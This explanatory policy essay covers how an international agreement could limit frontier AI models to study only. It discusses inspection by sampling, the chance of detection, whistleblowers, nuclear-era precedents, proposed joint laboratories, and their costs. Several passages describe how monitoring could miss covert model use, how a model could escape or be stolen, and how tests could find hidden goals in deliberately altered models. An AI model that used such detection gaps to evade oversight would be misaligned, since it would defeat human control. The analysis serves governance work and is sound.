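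But monitoring token volume would detect only large-scale use. A hundred coding agents would need 1 billion tokens a day, or 1% of the study budget, well within the allowance for errors. If each of the 4,000 mathematics problems that OpenAI gave its unreleased model took 10 million tokens, the whole project would have used 40 billion tokens, or two days of that allowance.

Random sampling works much better on small-scale use. If inspectors sample a fraction *f* of all jobs, and the screening software recognizes forbidden work with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* forbidden jobs is

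1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ.

Suppose inspectors sample 1% of jobs, the software detects half of the forbidden jobs in the sample, and each agent's daily work counts as one job. A hundred agents would then produce 500 forbidden jobs in five days, and the chance of catching at least one would be 92%. After ten days it would be over 99%. In the three-month version of Gan's game, one finding about every eight months would deter cheating, so this rate of detection is much faster than needed. Re-running 1% of the study budget would occupy only about 12 chips.

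Sampling also produces false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 1% of honest evaluations, inspectors who sample 200 a day will face two false alarms daily. Cankaya points out that an agreement would soon collapse if parties treated every technical fault as cheating, but deterrence would weaken if cheats could always blame a fault. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a clear finding of error or bad faith.

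Sampling can't settle cases like the mathematics project. Inspectors would have found the 4,000 jobs easily, but under the output-based definition the project was legitimate evaluation until OpenAI published the proofs. Inspectors have to track what happens to the outputs in such cases.

### Ideas that leave the facility

Limits on how much data may leave a facility protect models much better than they protect ideas. Plan A's data channel would need 23 days to carry a trillion-parameter model, but only 72 seconds to carry all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts, assuming each is 100 kilobytes. A better training algorithm might fit on one page, or in a researcher's memory, so inspectors cannot count the ideas that people extract from models as they can count chips.

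Inspectors could look for ideas where people write them down and where they apply them. A study-only lab should mostly send out reports about its models, so reviewers could read everything before it left and hold back anything that contained, for example, a new drug or a faster training method. Scher's catalogue includes review before publication and compares it with American law, which makes nuclear weapons designs secret by default.

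Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. A stolen training idea is most valuable in a large run, and the largest clusters would be monitored, so inspectors might discover the idea when somebody used it. This is a good way to check for stolen AI research, but it does not help with a military plan or a trading strategy, which may never need a large cluster again.

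Developing new ideas in AI research takes little compute at first. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100 GPUs. Openness can also help covert projects. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, all research is public, so when a company makes progress toward models that keep learning while in use, any covert projects soon know about it too.

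### Witnesses and the 28 mechanisms

People have to use a model's outputs, and those people are potential witnesses. Scher's 28 mechanisms are meant to enforce limits on AI research, but most would also apply to secret use of a withheld model, especially if the model was doing AI research. A few of the mechanisms prevent violations instead of detecting them.

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples |
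|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, signed statements from several employees |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Screening what models read and write, allowing only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Security for model weights, algorithms and data |

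Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising ways to find covert projects, and that automated code review and inference monitoring are the best ways to check declared organizations. Governments could set up whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements fairly easily, but monitoring what chips do still needs a lot of research.

Many of these measures have precedents. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Government inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

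In a study-only lab, inspectors could use interviews to check whether researchers were studying a model or using it. An inspector could pick a recorded job at random and ask the researcher what the lab had learned about the model from it. A researcher who had run a real experiment should be able to answer and show notes.

However, human witnesses may become scarcer. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep track of. Once models can do the research themselves, a secret project would need chips but hardly any experts. The withheld models are the most likely to gain this ability, so inspectors would increasingly have to rely on the technical checks.

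### The risk of exposing secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers that country's security. They find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

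AI inspections would have the same problem. Someone with full access to a lab could steal a model, copy its training methods or learn which military problems the lab was working on. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

AI 2040's *Plan A* avoids part of the problem by making AI research public, so that there are fewer secrets to protect, and by ensuring that each side could destroy the other's computing power. Governments that see their research lead as a military asset are unlikely to accept this.

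Cankaya's design is meant to prove compliance without revealing secrets. Only hashes routinely leave the facility. The sealed room contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set checks the same sample, and their results must match before any result leaves the room. The result normally reveals only that the sampled records were in order. Both sides monitor the outgoing line so that the inspectors' equipment can't secretly send anything else.

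This design is a promising way to protect commercial secrets. A study-only lab would have less to hide than an ordinary AI company, since it has no customers and intends to publish much of what it finds. But the design is still a draft, and even a tiny leak from the sealed room could matter because the computers inside handle model weights and training data.

Military secrets are harder to protect, because even the location or size of a facility may be sensitive, and inspectors cannot use network taps at a site they may not enter. The simplest rule would be to ban withheld models from classified facilities. Having a model there would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to judge what a military laboratory was using it for. They would still need to find out that it was there, and would depend mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to do so.

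## Jointly run institutions that train models only for study

Inspection is difficult largely because each party keeps its own frontier models, and inspectors have to judge how it uses them. The parties could instead close their separate programs and study models together in one laboratory. American officials faced a similar choice over nuclear energy in 1946.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan to control nuclear energy internationally. David Lilienthal chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was its scientific expert. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but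 they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

Their main reason was that peaceful and military nuclear work are nearly identical until the late stages. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so a country that promises not to build bombs can get most of the way to one without breaking that promise. Its neighbors' suspicion then gives them a reason to start secret programs of their own.

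The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and they could not search for a factory that used a principle they didn't know about.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such as operating small research reactors, under license. Reserving the dangerous work for the Authority would make violations much easier to recognize. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light", and nobody would have to find out what the uranium was for.

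A shared AI laboratory would have the same advantage. Under a deployment ban with separate laboratories, inspectors have to decide whether each job is study or use. If only the shared laboratory may train or hold frontier models, any frontier training run or copy of a frontier model elsewhere is a violation, whatever its purpose. Governments would also have no frontier models of their own to deploy if the agreement broke down. Inspectors would still have to distinguish study from use, but only inside the shared laboratory.

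However, a copied model is much easier to hide than a mine. The consultants thought a secret bomb program would need so many large and unusual plants that nobody could conceal it, whereas a stolen model needs only a modest number of undeclared chips.

The Authority would also have researched nuclear explosives. The consultants thought that ignorance of what such weapons could do was dangerous, and that a ban on studying them would prolong it. Supporters of study-only work make much the same argument against a complete halt.

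The plan relied on two technical beliefs that turned out to be wrong. Uranium seemed scarce enough for one agency to control, but by the 1950s it had proved more abundant (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The consultants also wanted to lease countries "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, which is not technically possible, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021). An AI agreement could rest on similar mistakes, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model requires, and a downloadable model that seems safe may become dangerous after further training.

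### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it harsher. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded guaranteed punishment for violators and wanted to remove the Security Council veto in such cases. The Soviet Union relied on that veto because the United States and its allies dominated the council.

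The order of the steps was also a problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, who objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

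The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first destroy all their atomic bombs within three months and work out the controls afterwards. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials valued their country's nuclear monopoly and expected it to last for years. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

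*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the researcher Boudreaux's lesson for AI that a plan that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. An American proposal that required China to declare all its chips while American companies kept training models would repeat Baruch's mistake. It would be better for both countries to close their programs in matching steps.

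The United States and China are more evenly matched in AI than the two sides were in 1946, when only one had atomic bombs. Chinese models are perhaps seven to nine months behind American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain might have been easier to reach in 1946 if the two sides had been equally powerful. But in Gan's agreement game, close rivals have less time to respond to cheating, so an agreement between them could be harder to keep even if it is easier to reach.

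An AI bargain is harder to make than a nuclear one because private companies own the frontier models. The American government owned its nuclear program and could have offered to hand it over, but a president would have to compel AI companies to give up their programs or pay them a great deal to do so.

### What existing proposals would let the institution do

None of the main AI proposals adopts a strict study-only charter. Some would give one institution a monopoly on frontier training but would eventually let it deploy its models. Others would set up a research center without stopping anyone else from training or deploying.

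Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most detailed early proposal for a monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to train models with more than a certain amount of compute. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best model at the time, and try to make equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would slowly move on to stronger models if it succeeded, or stop and wait for new ideas if it failed.

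This resembles a study-only program at first, but Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific breakthroughs, such as new medicines, made with specialized AI. They imagine member countries later using its general-purpose models to automate much of the economy. *Taking control* (2023) urged governments to endorse MAGIC at that year's AI safety summit in Britain and to hold another summit three months later to establish it.

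The investor Ian Hogarth had described a similar arrangement, "the Island", in the *Financial Times* that April. Researchers would work on the most powerful AI in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and governments would ban such work elsewhere. Companies could sell the resulting systems "off-island" only after researchers proved them safe. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarizes the essay's broader appeal to AI companies to cooperate, put safety first and accept some government oversight.

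Hogarth modeled the island on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which many other proposals also invoke. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits the call for a "CERN for AI" to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted a large international project that shared its results with the world. People have since used the phrase for very different plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a project that supplies computing power to any large research effort, one that works on public goods such as clean energy, and a "CERN for AI Safety" that tries to understand and control AI systems.

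The last of these comes closest to a study-only institution, but the proposal leaves open how the institution would share access to its model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a similar AI Safety Project, which would have its own compute and access to companies' models. Its research would include how to deploy models safely, and the companies would keep selling them.

European plans mostly aim at competitiveness. *CERN for AI*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), starts from the concern that no single European government or company can afford to compete in large general-purpose models. In April 2025 the European Union announced "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. According to the plan, as quoted by AIwire (2025), CERN's ambition inspired them, but their purpose is to help companies and researchers train models.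 Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the case Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens made in February 2026 for a single research center modeled on CERN. They too want it to restore Europe's technological sovereignty.

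That same month, the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to train a European frontier model. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, the winning consortium, EUROPA, will build a model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, and will release it as open source rather than keep it for study only.

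Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an institution to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join. Members would need the project's permission for any training run outside the project above 10²⁷ operations.

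Deployment under this plan would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to block any deployment but not to approve one alone. Even with the votes of all eight other founders, who would share 15%, it would only just reach two-thirds. Forethought published the plan as unfinished work, and its author has since become less sure that such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

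| Proposal | May others train frontier models? | May the institution deploy its models? |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No | Yes, once it judges them safe |
| Hogarth's island | No | Yes, once researchers prove them safe |
| AI Safety Project | Yes | It would mainly study companies' models |
| CFG's CERN for AI | Yes | Yes |
| EU frontier model competition | Yes | Yes, as open source |
| Forethought's project | Only with its permission | Yes, by a two-thirds vote |

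### A study-only charter

A strict charter would combine MAGIC's monopoly with the output-based definition of deployment. It might have six rules:

1. The laboratory trains and runs frontier models only to learn about those models. Nobody else may train or hold one.
2. A scientific board proposes each training run. The members vote on it, and the United States and China can each block it.
3. Models stay on the laboratory's own computers, and researchers from several countries work on each one together.
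4. The laboratory publishes its findings unless they would help someone build stronger models or weapons.
5. No member receives a finding with military uses before the others do.
6. An independent panel judges whether the evidence justifies deployment, and the members then vote. The laboratory's management has no vote.

The two vetoes would make it easy to block training a new model, which seems right, since a deadlock only means that researchers go on studying the models they have. But a veto over punishment could let a violator escape, and Baruch spent much of his effort fighting a veto of that kind. Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably mattered little, since the only real punishment for a great power would have been war.

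The board should also have to say which questions its scientists can't answer by studying existing models. Otherwise they might always ask for a larger model, because larger models are more interesting to study.

**Access to weights.** Forethought proposes encrypting each model and dividing it among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. This would protect a model in storage, but researchers can't study an encrypted model in the usual way, because the chips need the unencrypted parameters to run it. A government that seized the building during an experiment might get the whole model.

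Under Plan A, researchers would submit analysis programs without seeing the weights. That probably wouldn't be enough for a study-only laboratory, because its researchers often won't know what they are looking for until they see it. The laboratory could let a small resident staff examine the weights and activations directly, while outside scientists submitted programs.

CERN's founding convention requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory could not safely copy that rule. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a safety technique that makes a small model as capable as a larger one. Anyone who applied it to a large model would get a much more powerful one. The researchers therefore propose vetting research even before sharing it with scientists in member countries.

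Medical findings would cause a different problem. The charter would let researchers publish a new drug if a pattern they noticed in a model's activations had pointed them to it, but they would have to keep the same drug secret if the model had proposed it when asked. Patients would be unlikely to accept that distinction. The rule makes some sense, because researchers who find the pattern themselves understand why the drug might work and don't have to trust the model, but the drug's origin would matter little once it had passed clinical trials.

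**Military findings.** CERN's convention also says that the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". An AI laboratory could adopt the same words and still discover a weapon by accident. If its researchers found a weakness in a widely used encryption method, they could tell the people who maintain the method, wait for a repair and then inform every member at once. That would not work for a way to make a virus deadlier, because there may be no repair. The laboratory would have to keep such a finding secret, and each government would wonder whether the other members' scientists had told their own governments.

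The Acheson committee faced a similar problem before any agreement existed. In its letter to the Secretary of State, it estimated that the information needed just to negotiate could cut as much as a year from the five years a capable country would need to build a bomb.

The laboratory's staff would have a reason to keep finding new questions, because their jobs would depend on the ban. Companies and governments that wanted products would have a reason to end the study early. The panel that decides when the study ends should therefore include neither group and should rely on tests that members agreed on beforehand, such as whether researchers can find the hidden goals in deliberately altered models.

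The panel would need some of the same expertise as the laboratory to judge the laboratory's evidence, though, and there may be few experts who have never worked for the laboratory or an AI company. Members could reduce this problem by giving rival teams the same models and comparing their conclusions.

### What it would cost

CERN's annual budget is roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs, or about $1.5 billion. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026, judging by its revenue and adjusted operating loss. That is about $1.6 billion a week, more than CERN's budget for a year.

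A study-only laboratory would need to spend far less, since it would have no customers to serve. The table shows the estimated cost of a laboratory with 100,000 chips comparable to H100s, the same number as in one European gigafactory. The chip price comes from the 2025 figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s, and the other inputs are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
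| Chips | $3.1 billion, replaced every four years | $780 million |
| Buildings and power equipment | $1.2 billion, spread over 15 years | $80 million |
| Electricity | 100 megawatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $70 million |
| Staff | 1,000 people at $500,000 each | $500 million |
| **Total** | | **$1.43 billion** |

This is close to CERN's budget. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, the laboratory could perform 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 16 weeks. The European competition is much more modest. FCT's *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge* says the winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for one year.

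The estimate assumes that nobody else is developing stronger models. If companies could keep training, the laboratory would have to match them or study weaker models. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, more than 600 times CERN's annual budget. Forethought would also like its own project to train models three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise build.

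A global ban would therefore make the laboratory affordable, but others would lose much more than the laboratory costs. Investors in AI companies are paying mostly for future products, so governments would have to compensate them or face their opposition. Everyone else would go without those products.

### Accidents in an exempt laboratory

A model that escapes from an international laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. If training above some limit is too risky for everyone else, it's hard to see why an international staff should be allowed to do it, and if it isn't, governments will ask why their own laboratories can't do it.

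One reply is that a single laboratory is safer than several. In the invented example used earlier, five developers that each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe produce a total risk of 41%, compared with 10% for one laboratory. A single laboratory would also have less reason to hurry. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams neglect safety only to beat their rivals, so a team without rivals would take every precaution.

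This reply shows that a shared laboratory is better than a race, but not that it is better than a halt. To be better than a halt, the laboratory has to produce findings valuable enough to justify its risk. Suppose a halt would eventually end and the five developers would then run their 41% risk. If the laboratory itself carried a 10% risk, it would have to reduce the later risk by at least 16% to be the better choice. That seems achievable if interpretability works well. But someone who expects the first truly dangerous model to escape from any laboratory would estimate the laboratory's risk at much more than 10% and prefer a halt.

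### Theft and the value of mixed teams

Theft would be more damaging under a monopoly than it is today, because the public would still be using much older models. Hausenloy and colleagues propose isolated networks, background checks, monitoring of scientists' private lives and prison for leaks. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that governments can keep such a secret. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies penetrated the project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come from Britain, an American ally.

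The laboratory could delete each model once researchers had finished with it, so that there would be less to steal. But researchers couldn't then study it again with better tools.

Mixed teams would make cheating easier to notice. A Chinese researcher working beside American colleagues every day would learn more about their work than an inspector could from sampled records. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority's scientists to act as inspectors when they visited national laboratories, partly because the scientists could also give the laboratories useful advice. But any researcher with enough access to notice cheating could also steal something.

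Hausenloy and colleagues would admit many countries to the moratorium but only a few to the most sensitive research, so the excluded countries would have to trust those inside. A reasonable compromise is to staff each sensitive project with people from the United States, China and at least one country that neither controls. Small countries would still have to trust others, but the two governments most able to break the agreement could watch each other.

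### Control of the laboratory

A monopoly on frontier AI would give great power to whoever controlled it. In 1946 a Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation predicted that any international atomic authority would really be American. Forethought's project would give China the same reason for suspicion, since the United States would have a majority of the votes and half the computing power.

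A study-only rule limits this power only while people obey it, and a government could seize the building and break it. Barnard and colleagues proposed handling the same risk by spreading nuclear plants among countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. Doing the same with models would leave several governments holding them just as they stopped trusting one another. Deleting the models seems better. Forethought would give leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centers. The switches could stop a host government from running the models there, but not from using copies it had already taken elsewhere.

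### Slow decisions

Forethought worries that an international project would be bureaucratic enough to fall behind its competitors or make dangerous mistakes. A study-only laboratory with a real monopoly can work more slowly because it has no legal competitors. But delays while members argued would help a secret project catch up, and would postpone the benefits of better AI.

Poor research is probably a greater danger than slow voting. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralizing safety work could reduce the variety of ideas, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. However, more sites would give thieves more targets. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that if companies kept any programs of their own, they might leave safety to the shared laboratory, and recommends offering their safety researchers joint appointments.

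### Pressure to deploy

Members would have strong reasons to use what they had paid for. Hausenloy and colleagues count on shared medicines and economic gains to attract countries to MAGIC, but a study-only laboratory could offer only its findings and a lower risk of disaster. Nuclear policy shifted from control toward sharing within a few years. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries nuclear knowledge if they promised not to build weapons. His program led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them, as the Authority proposed in 1946 would have. Summerscales notes that several countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology, including India and Pakistan, later built bombs.

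If an undeployed model could probably design a vaccine during a pandemic, few governments would let people die to protect the charter's rule on outputs, and it is not clear that they should. The charter could plan for this by letting members release a single output for a stated purpose, provided that independent scientists tested it first and every country received it at the same time. The model would stay in the laboratory. Members would then ask for the same exception for cancer drugs and better batteries, so the exception would need a strict limit, such as a unanimous vote for each release.
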